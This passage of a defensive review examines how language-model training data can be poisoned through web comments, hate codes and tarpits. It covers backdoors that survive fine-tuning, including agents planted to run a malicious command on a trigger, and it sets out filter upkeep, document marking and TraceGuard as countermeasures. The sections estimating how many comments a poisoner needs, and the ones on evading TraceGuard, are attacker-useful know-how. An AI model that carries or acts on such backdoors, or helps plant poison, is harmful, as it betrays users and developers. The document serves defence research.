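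Wikipedia is a small part of most training sets, however. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, examines a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. It introduces HalfLife, a method of estimating the inclusion probability, which is the chance that material placed on the web ends up in a finished training set:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page survives filtering)

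P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot, of which 3.4% had comments. To estimate the others, the researchers replaced existing comments in saved pages with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools behind Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Rules on length, symbols and repetition then passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what remained, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three steps.

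These survival rates depended mostly on the page around the comment. The test comments made little difference, since 7.2% of the pages survived filtering with their original comments. Repeatedly rewording the test comments to suit the filters didn't significantly improve survival either.

Using the same method, the researchers found that a poisoner could not use advertising to get text into the saved pages. Those pages had more than a million advertising slots, but none contained a text advertisement, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code.

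According to the paper, 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than the whole of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. That comparison exaggerates the threat, because to affect 0.13% of the archive, someone would have to post billions of comments, one on every page that has a comment section. The 0.13% estimate is more useful for working out how many attempts a small attack would need.

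The estimate is still rough. It counts every page that shows comments, although the paper's survey suggests that only about 23% accept comments from people without an account. It leaves out spam filters and moderators, and it assumes that the crawler saves the page after the comment appears. All of these make the true probability lower. But the estimate is for pages picked at random, and a real attacker could choose more suitable ones. Another developer's pipeline would give a different figure.

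None of the stages filters for harm, which is the estimate's most important limit for coded hate. A comment full of slurs has the same estimated chance of inclusion as one about printers. The 0.13% is therefore a starting point for a pipeline that doesn't screen for hate, and a developer who does screen for it would have to add another factor to the estimate.

Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web pages before training. In one test, 65.3% of false or biased claims survived the paraphrasing, but only 1.2% of passages of random characters did. In harmful questions and answers, the content survived in 70.0% of cases and the trigger in 6.7%. The researchers didn't test coded language. A model that took the fishing forum's code literally might change "pigeons" to "birds", which would keep the post's apparent meaning but destroy the code.

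### How much poison a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Until recently, researchers usually described poison as a percentage. If an attacker had to supply a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

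They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

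The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They tested it by resuming training on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

Making a model hateful may take more than 250 forum comments. Producing gibberish after a trigger is about the simplest behaviour a model can learn, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more examples. Their documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. HalfLife's test comments would be about 50 tokens each, so 250 of those documents contain as much text as roughly 8,400 comments. No one has tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more when the poison is this short.

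### What lasts through later training

Fine-tuning may overwrite what a model learned from the poison during pretraining. HalfLife tested this with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers added short texts that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the reverse. The table gives the change in this rate for the largest model, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on clean data.

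| Poison as a share of training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining produced a clear bias, and instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers) removed most of it. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias at the highest share of poison, while the two largest kept less than 15%. When the poison had no labels marking it as a question and answer, the largest model had no measurable bias left after tuning.

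Even the lowest share in the table, 0.001%, amounts to roughly 10,000 comments for the largest model. That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or about 40 per parameter, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens. These comments shifted the finished model's preferences by 2.3 points.

Other attacks last better. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models to be helpful and safe. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

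- a backdoor that made the model write gibberish, which also lasted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned
- a backdoor that made it repeat its private instructions
- a general bias towards certain products and false facts, with no trigger

The failed attack was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. It is the closest of the four to coded hate, since some of those requests were for hateful text. Given the trigger and a request for a xenophobic speech, a poisoned model began to comply but soon produced nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, so a larger model might learn it better.

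The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The poison, again 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, taught the models to run a malicious command when a trigger appeared. All later training used clean data and included fine-tuning, training on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

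The backdoor survived all of it. With a trigger that occurred naturally in users' requests, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The figure was 10.5% with a rare trigger that an attacker would have to plant. The models almost never produced the command without a trigger and did as well as clean models on standard tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

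The effect was much weaker with much less poison. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Still, the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

Larger models lost more of the poison's effect during fine-tuning in the HalfLife tests, but kept more of it in Hu and colleagues' tests. One plausible reason for the difference is the kind of behaviour involved. A preference between companies affects many possible answers, and ordinary fine-tuning examples may counteract it. A fixed command tied to a trigger rarely comes up in clean training, so nothing corrects it. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that isn't a memorised string would last as well.

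Hostility towards a group is much more like a preference than a fixed command. The HalfLife results are therefore probably the better guide to what would happen if someone tried to spread a hateful attitude through comments, though the models in that study were far smaller than current commercial ones. A backdoor that produced one particular hateful sentence might last longer, but none of these studies tested that.

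### Poison already on the web

All the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) traced material that people had put online to interfere with AI training. These people oppose scraping the web for AI. Some run crawler tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of generated pages. Others serve crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors.

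Common Crawl saved 564 different documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026. Of these, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's own tarpit, and 14 from a data-poisoning service called Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites, so the count doesn't show how widely other people have deployed the tools.

The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found a single Nepenthes page, which contained nonsense about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". The language filter had classed it as English with high confidence. The page came from a 2025 crawl, since FineWeb didn't yet include the 2026 ones. One page of nonsense would not affect a model, but it shows that such material can pass through a real pipeline into a released training set.

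The researchers also ran the tools' output through four public filtering pipelines. The clearest result was for Poison Fountain's code. Three people checked a sample of 164 code documents and found errors in 66.5%, yet 93.6% of the code survived filtering, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Filtering barely changed the share with errors because the pipeline checked the code's form, not its correctness.

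Results for text were more mixed. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text survived, depending on the pipeline, compared with no more than 6.7% of the text that the researchers generated with the Nepenthes and Iocaine tarpits. The pipelines can therefore remove a lot of poison, but they filter on features such as page layout, which also leads them to remove real technical documentation.

In a more direct test, the researchers paired each poisoned example from three published attacks with its clean original and filtered both. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. None of the four pipelines was designed to detect poison or hate. The researchers didn't train a model on any of the material, so how it would affect one is unknown.

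None of these studies documents anyone using hate codes to poison a model. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the researchers were looking for other things. Carlini and colleagues checked two image datasets for pictures replaced after their web addresses changed owners and found no sign of an attack. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced only tools that people had discussed on Reddit.

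The people who discuss sabotaging AI also don't seem to be especially hateful. Within the same Reddit community, people who posted about action against AI were less likely than others to write toxic posts. Only 4.6% of the 3,312 posts about such action involved data poisoning. These posts are weak evidence about extremists on 4chan or Telegram, who may have different aims.

### What drift adds

The effect of drift can still be estimated for a hypothetical attack. Suppose a poisoner wants *n* hateful documents in the finished training set, *p* is the inclusion probability without a harm filter, and *r* is the recall of a harm filter that the developer then adds. The expected number of attempts is:

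attempts = *n* / (*p* × (1 − *r*))

With *n* = 250 and *p* = 0.13%, a poisoner needs about 190,000 attempts if the pipeline has no harm filter. The table adds a hypothetical filter that catches 90% of hate in familiar terms but only 30% of hate in new codes. HalfLife counts every page tried as an attempt, including the 96.6% without comments, so the last column shows how many comments the poisoner would post.

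| Harm filter | Attempts | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| 90% recall (familiar terms) | 1.9 million | 65,000 |
| 30% recall (new codes) | 275,000 | 9,300 |

A poisoner who switched to new codes would need only a seventh as many comments, because the filter would miss 70% of them instead of 10%. The ratio depends only on those two miss rates, so it stays the same even if HalfLife's estimate or the figure of 250 is wrong. The last few points of recall matter so much because raising recall from 90% to 99% would multiply the number of attempts needed by ten, to about 19 million. Hu and colleagues similarly write that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop an attack this small.

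The calculation assumes that all the poison is hateful, that the filter catches it as often as it catches other hate, and that the filter's decisions are unrelated to those of the other filters. It also assumes that the coded version teaches the model as much as the open one would. Some of these assumptions are doubtful, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction.

Moderation could make codes more useful to a poisoner. If website moderators deleted half of the openly hateful comments before a crawler arrived, but only a tenth of the coded ones, the advantage of coded comments would grow from sevenfold to almost thirteenfold. Languages without a maintained code list are another weak point, because filters probably catch little coded hate in them, even when the codes are old.

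Codes could be less useful to a poisoner when the filter scores whole pages. If such a filter caught only 40% of openly hateful comments in long threads and 30% of coded ones, a poisoner using a code would need only about one-seventh fewer attempts to get the same number of comments through.

The assumption about learning is the most doubtful, because the model may fail to learn a new code's hidden meaning, just as the filter fails to detect it. A poisoner could also plant posts that explain the code, but a filter would catch those more easily. The model can learn the meaning of a widely used code from other text, but researchers have had more time to list such a code. The best codes for a poisoner would be those that many people use but developers have not yet added to their filters, which is another reason to keep the listing lag short.

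The figure of 250 is also a low estimate of what the poisoner needs, since it comes from long documents that taught a model to write gibberish. If changing an attitude took at least the 10,000 comments in HalfLife's smallest test, every number in the table would be 40 times as large. Even with new codes, the poisoner would then have to post about 370,000 comments, which might shift the model's attitude by a few points, and larger models mostly lose that shift in fine-tuning.

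### Poison that needs no code

Most of the attacks in these studies have nothing to do with hate. They make a model write gibberish, reveal its instructions, recommend a product, run a command or produce faulty code. Even a filter that caught all hateful text would let nearly all of this poison through, so drift in hateful language makes no difference to these attacks. Zhang and colleagues expect that toxicity filters might catch some of the examples that train a model to comply with harmful requests, and that a check for improbable text might catch the gibberish. They think the biased claims and the examples that teach a model to repeat its instructions would pass most filters, because both are in normal English.

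Someone who wants to spread hate may not need a code. A page of Holocaust denial can look like historical writing, and a false statistic about immigrants and crime contains no slur. Text like this can pass a hate filter, and unlike a coded post, it directly states what the writer wants the model to believe. Plain falsehoods therefore probably work better than codes for changing a model's beliefs.

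Codes would be more useful to someone who wants a model to use extremist language, perhaps to embarrass its developer or to make the language seem normal. But that person would be adding to a large existing supply. Benzoni's study found about 305,000 antisemitic posts from a seven-month period, compared with the 9,300 comments in the table. It is unknown how many of those posts will reach a training set, but the comments people write for each other are likely to affect a model's general attitudes more than a poisoner's additions would. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, may appear nowhere else in the data. A few hundred of the poisoner's documents can then be enough, because they are the only examples the model has.

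## Keeping a filter up to date and limiting what it misses

A new code gets past filters only until developers learn what it means. They can then remove the old posts that use it from the stored archive before training the next model.

### One code and two models

Suppose the "pigeons" code had the following history, with invented dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Forum members start writing "pigeons" for immigrants |
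| June 2025 | A developer filters an archive that runs to the end of May 2025 |
| July 2025 | Training of model A begins |
| November 2025 | A researcher explains the code, and the developer lists it |
| February 2026 | The developer filters the archive again, now extended to January 2026 |
| March 2026 | Training of model B begins |

The listing lag was 20 months. Model A trained on about 15 months of coded posts. Model B trained on few of them, or none, although its archive covers more of the period when the forum used the code. The second search had no effect on model A, which people may keep using for years. If the developer had made model B by continuing to train model A, model B would have started with whatever model A had learned.

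Model B is still exposed to codes that nobody had listed by February 2026. A simple formula gives their number:

unlisted codes in use = new codes per year × average listing lag in years

If 20 lasting codes appear each year and reach the filter's list after an average of 18 months, about 30 are in use but unlisted on any given day. Searching the archive again removes last year's codes, but newer ones have taken their place by then, so only listing codes sooner reduces the number unlisted.

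Using hindsight to correct a filter's mistakes also requires keeping the unfiltered archive. A developer who stores only the filtered version can remove more pages, but cannot restore the complaints about real pigeons that an earlier filter deleted by mistake.

Keeping a filter up to date takes a modest amount of computing. The full filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. Checking one new code should take far less, because a plain text search can find the pages that contain it, and only those pages need a classifier. Rescoring every page with an improved classifier would take about as much computing as the original run.

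### The upkeep cycle

A developer can do the first three of these steps continuously and the other four before each training run:

1. **Watch source communities.** Many codes circulate on a few forums for years before they spread. News events need watching too, since they can produce a code within days.
2. **Propose codes.** Discovery software and human readers each find codes that the other misses.
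3. **Review them.** Someone who knows the community reads posts that use each candidate, rejects hoaxes, and writes the list entry.
4. **Update the list and the classifier.** The new training examples should include harmless uses, or the classifier may learn that the word itself is hateful.
5. **Test on old and new data.** A time-split test shows whether recall on new codes has improved. The developer should also check that recall on old codes hasn't fallen.
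6. **Search the archive again.** Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, counted harmful phrases in their training data with Infini-gram, an index for exact phrases in very large text collections. The same kind of index could show how often a new code occurs before the developer decides what to remove.
7. **Record the version used.** Each training run needs a note of the list, classifier, threshold and prompts behind it, and the date of the last search.

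The record in step 7 is easy to neglect, but without it a developer who learns of a code in 2027 can't tell which models trained on text containing it. Developers could copy the practice used for lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source program for testing language models. Its contributors give each test a version number. When a change makes new results incomparable with old ones, they raise the number and record the date and a description of the change.

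### An adaptive word list

In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) built a system that does much of steps 2 to 4. They merged public lists of slurs and abusive words, then removed duplicates, words from other languages and words that are usually harmless, such as "India", which Hatebase listed as a slur. That left 749 seed words. A program then searched a collection of posts and proposed words whose vectors had a similarity of at least 0.75 to that of a seed word, where 1 is the maximum. People checked every proposal and rejected 36%. The longest updated list, made by using BERT to compare words, had 1,433 entries.

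The case for updating filters rests partly on a test in which an older classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on a newer dataset. The drop probably comes more from differences in labeling than from any change in language, because the two datasets define their categories differently and the newer tweets, from 2016 and 2017, were written at about the same time as the older ones.

The team tried three updated lists with each of two simple classifiers. Recall for hate rose from 74% to 93% in one of the six combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one, while precision rose in all six. A longer list would normally do the opposite, catching more hate but raising more false alarms.

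A second, hybrid system gives a BERT-type classifier extra inputs that show which listed words a post contains. The table shows the published accuracy (in per cent) of the three strongest classifiers, averaged over six test sets.

| Classifier | No list | 749 seed words | 1,433 updated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 84.2 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| HurtBERT | 81.0 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 82.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |

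For two of the three, having a list at all produced nearly all the gain, and updating it added less than a point. In their abstract, Ali and colleagues report 95% accuracy for most datasets, but only 3 of the 36 combinations of classifier and test set reached that with the updated list. The scores also don't separate new words from old ones, so they are weak evidence about new codes.

On 76,378 unlabelled posts from 2021 and 2022, the hybrid flagged 663 and an existing moderation service flagged 678; both flagged 598 of the same posts. The posts that only the hybrid flagged included "typical sigma behavior", which few people would call hate speech. The hybrid missed a post containing "halfwits" because the word was not on its list. The system covers only English, and the team left removing outdated words for later work.

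The human check is the part most worth copying. In 2016, 4chan users launched "Operation Google", replacing slurs with the names of technology companies to corrupt Google's toxicity classifier. Ali and colleagues argue that their method would expose such substitutions, and it probably would, since the company names would appear in the same sentences as slurs. But a system that added the names to its list automatically would delete ordinary writing about those companies. If no one reviewed the list, a patient adversary could use the same tactic to censor an innocent word or the name of a group.

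### Classifiers that change or disappear

A developer with an excellent code list may still rely on someone else's classifier. Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and its users will get no direct help moving to another tool, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter pretraining data.

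An outside tool can also change while it is still running. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without assigning version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. A developer who used the same threshold to filter two halves of an archive a year apart could have applied two different standards without noticing. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A developer who submitted the forty-comment fishing thread in one piece would have received a score for only the first few comments.

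The replacements also have weaknesses. Developers can download Detoxify and keep it, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Open models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy, which could include a list of codes, but the developer then has to save every version of that policy. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers for new projects. A saved copy can't change or disappear, but its coverage of codes will go out of date, as with any classifier.

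Anyone who still uses Perspective should score a dated test set before the shutdown and keep the results, because a threshold chosen for one classifier does not carry over to another. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which can serve as a shared baseline. They also warn against using the same tool to filter the data and grade the finished model, because its mistakes would then go unnoticed at both stages.

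### Defences that use other clues

Regular updates shorten the delay before a new code is listed, but can't eliminate it. Other defences rely on where a text came from, when it appeared or how it relates to the rest of the data, so they may work on codes that nobody has listed. The table gives their likely effect on coded posts that people write for each other, and on an adversary who can spend months preparing. Most of the entries are inferences from how the defences work.

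| Defence | Ordinary coded posts | Patient adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking sources | Removes many, because codes are concentrated on certain forums | Can build or acquire a source with a good record |
| Treating comments separately | Helps on news sites and blogs; on a forum, comments are the main content | Can publish whole pages |
| Comparing snapshots | Little effect, because codes spread gradually | Can post slowly |
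| Holding back recent data | Helps with codes that get listed during the delay | Can wait, though others have longer to notice |
| Marking documents | Depends on how the developer chooses what to mark | Can write text that looks ordinary |
| TraceGuard | Untested | Can vary the wording, which sometimes weakens the attack |

**Tracking sources.** Zhang and colleagues concluded from their study of poisoned content on the web that developers need to check either the correctness of content or its source. The closest test of source checks is *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which studied a system that looks up building regulations to answer questions. The most effective defence rejected every document that was not on a list of approved files. It blocked all poisoned passages, but some attacks still succeeded through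 summaries the system had built from the documents. Such a list can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new regulation, and nobody has approved most of the documents in a web crawl.

Checking file fingerprints is a stricter form of source check for pictures, but it discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues revisited a dataset of 3.3 million pictures five years after its first download. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. The check would therefore have rejected 62% of the available pictures, though many had presumably just been resized. It would also still accept a hateful meme that was in the dataset from the start.

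Blocking whole categories of sites is simpler. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested this on a program that searches the web and writes reports. Blocking sites with user-written content lowered the average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26, but that score mostly reflects how well the program writes. The block removed useful community expertise and missed publicly editable sites that weren't on its list. A language model trained without such sites would probably lose more, since forums are a main source of informal language.

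**Treating comments separately.** *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes either deleting comments during text extraction or filtering them separately, but doesn't test either option. The idea looks feasible because 85.2% of the pages with comments used the WordPress publishing system, so a program could recognise most comment sections from the page's code. The developer has to do this during extraction, before the code is removed. A separate filter seems better than deletion because it could apply a stricter threshold to comments without losing all of them.

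The same paper suggests comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating pages with new user content as riskier. This method is also untested. It requires at least two copies of each page, and most of its warnings would be false because a busy news site gains harmless comments every day. It is better suited to detecting a sudden flood of similar comments than to detecting a code that spreads over two years.

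**Holding back recent data.** The delay needed depends on how quickly people notice the problem. On English Wikipedia, only about 32% of the reversals that Carlini and colleagues studied came more than an hour after the edit, so a short wait before taking a snapshot would exclude much of the vandalism. Hate codes need a far longer delay. If the developer in the "pigeons" example had held back the latest 12 months of data, model A would have trained on about 3 months of coded posts instead of 15, but it would also have had no information about the past year. A reasonable compromise is to hold back only recent forum posts and comments while keeping recent news.

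### Marking documents instead of deleting them

A developer can also keep suspicious text and mark it, so that the model learns to treat it differently. While pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters, Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token at 5% of the positions throughout harmful passages. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that token.

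The team tested how well the protection lasts by fine-tuning the models on harmless maths problems and then making harmful requests. Models trained with the warning token from pretraining complied about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for models trained with it only later. The 8% figure also depends on other additions to the data, including rewritten versions of harmful pages and lessons about why those pages are harmful. Deletion alone did worse than no filtering, with a model trained on only the safest pages complying with 43.8% of the requests, compared with 38.8% for one trained on unfiltered data.

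Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used marks in a different way. A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text. Their model reads the marked tokens as context but gets no training to produce them:

loss = −Σ (1 − *lᵢ*) log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens)

Here *xᵢ* is a token, *p* is the probability the model gives it, and *lᵢ* is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the rest. To predict a calm reply to an insult, for instance, the model has to understand the insult. The team continued pretraining a billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. The model recognised toxic text better than one trained on the same documents in the normal way, and its output was much less toxic.

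Both methods need a classifier to decide what to mark. Wang and colleagues used the small Dolma classifier, which would leave most coded posts unmarked, so the model would learn to produce them as usual. A developer could avoid this by marking every comment from a forum where codes are common, whether or not a classifier flags it, though neither study tested that.

Marks also make mistakes less harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a stronger model to check documents that its safety classifier had rated harmful. The stronger model gave a lower score to 85% of documents at the second-highest level mentioned in the audit and 98% of those at the highest. Deleting all of these documents would have removed a good deal of text for little reason, whereas marking them keeps the text and lets the developer correct the scores before the next run.

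When text has to be deleted, removing a passage may be better than removing the whole document. In experiments with medical knowledge, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models were easier to train to refuse medical questions when their training data had been filtered by token rather than by document. That may not apply to hate, because a model has to recognise hateful text to refuse it, whereas it can refuse a medical question because the subject is unfamiliar.

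### TraceGuard

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, published in September, look for signs of poisoning in the relationships between examples. Their method works on pairs of pictures and text. It starts from the observation that a small amount of poison can change a model only if the poisoned examples all push it in the same direction, which tends to leave a shared pattern. It has four steps:

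1. A program uses CLIP to find the ten nearest neighbours of every picture and every text.
2. Six measurements look for odd patterns. Four test whether pairs with similar pictures also have similar texts, and the reverse. One counts how many texts share a phrase, and one tests whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its picture's neighbours better.
3. The program combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the most suspicious 10%.
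4. It chooses a cut-off where pairs with high counts separate from the rest, then adjusts the selection, for instance by adding pairs that share a phrase common among the suspects but rare elsewhere.

To use TraceGuard, the developer doesn't need to know the type of attack or the amount of poison. Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next-best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned pairs and 23.0% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded no more than 1% of the time on a model trained on data filtered by TraceGuard.

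High recall did not always stop an attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, yet the trained model did what the attacker wanted 94% of the time, about as often as without the filter. An attacker who knows the method can also adapt. When Li and colleagues divided one attack's target text between two wordings, recall fell to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. Another disguise reduced recall to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%.

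For web-scale data, the amount of poison is a bigger problem. In the attack that the team tested at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poison at every rate below 5%. In a dataset of a billion pairs, 5% would be 50 million, whereas the pretraining attacks on language models described earlier used 0.1% or less. The filter also deleted 5–10% of the pairs in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of those in a mixed one. The team measured running time on up to about 600,000 pairs, and the time taken by the early stages grew roughly in proportion to the data.

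Nobody has tried TraceGuard on hateful memes. A slogan repeated under many different pictures might produce the kind of pattern it looks for, but so would a harmless joke repeated the same way. For now, TraceGuard is better suited to a small fine-tuning set from an untrusted source than to a web crawl.

### Repair after training

For a model that has already trained on a code, such as model A, the remaining options are tests, corrective training and output filters.

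A developer can run behavioural tests as soon as a code is listed. For "pigeons", the developer might prompt the model to continue sentences about pigeons at the harbour and compare the results with those for sentences about gulls. If only the pigeon sentences lead to hostile remarks about people, the model has probably learned the code. Finding no difference is less informative, because the effect, like a backdoor, may appear only with a particular wording. The tests also can't cover codes that nobody has listed.

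Corrective training uses examples of good answers to coded prompts. It can work well, since even general instruction tuning removed most of the planted preferences in the HalfLife experiments. But the correction may not last. After safety training, Maini and colleagues' models all complied with almost no harmful requests. The normally pretrained one then lost much of that protection during the training on maths problems. The requests were openly harmful, so the loss for coded ones could be larger or smaller. A developer should therefore repeat the tests for listed codes after every further round of training, even if it has nothing to do with hate.

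An output filter checks what a model writes before the user receives it. A developer can add a new code to it within hours, without changing the model, but it will have the same gaps as the training-data filter if both use the same classifier. The stronger offline classifier that *A Different Approach to AI Safety* recommends could also check logs of past output and find coded answers that the live filter missed, though only after users had read them. The output filter also has to tell hateful uses of a code from innocent ones, or it will block answers to ordinary questions about pigeons.

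Output filters protect only the services that run them. When a developer releases a model's weights for download, users can run it without the filter, and the developer can't recall the copies. For such a model, searching the archive before training is the developer's last dependable chance to remove a code.
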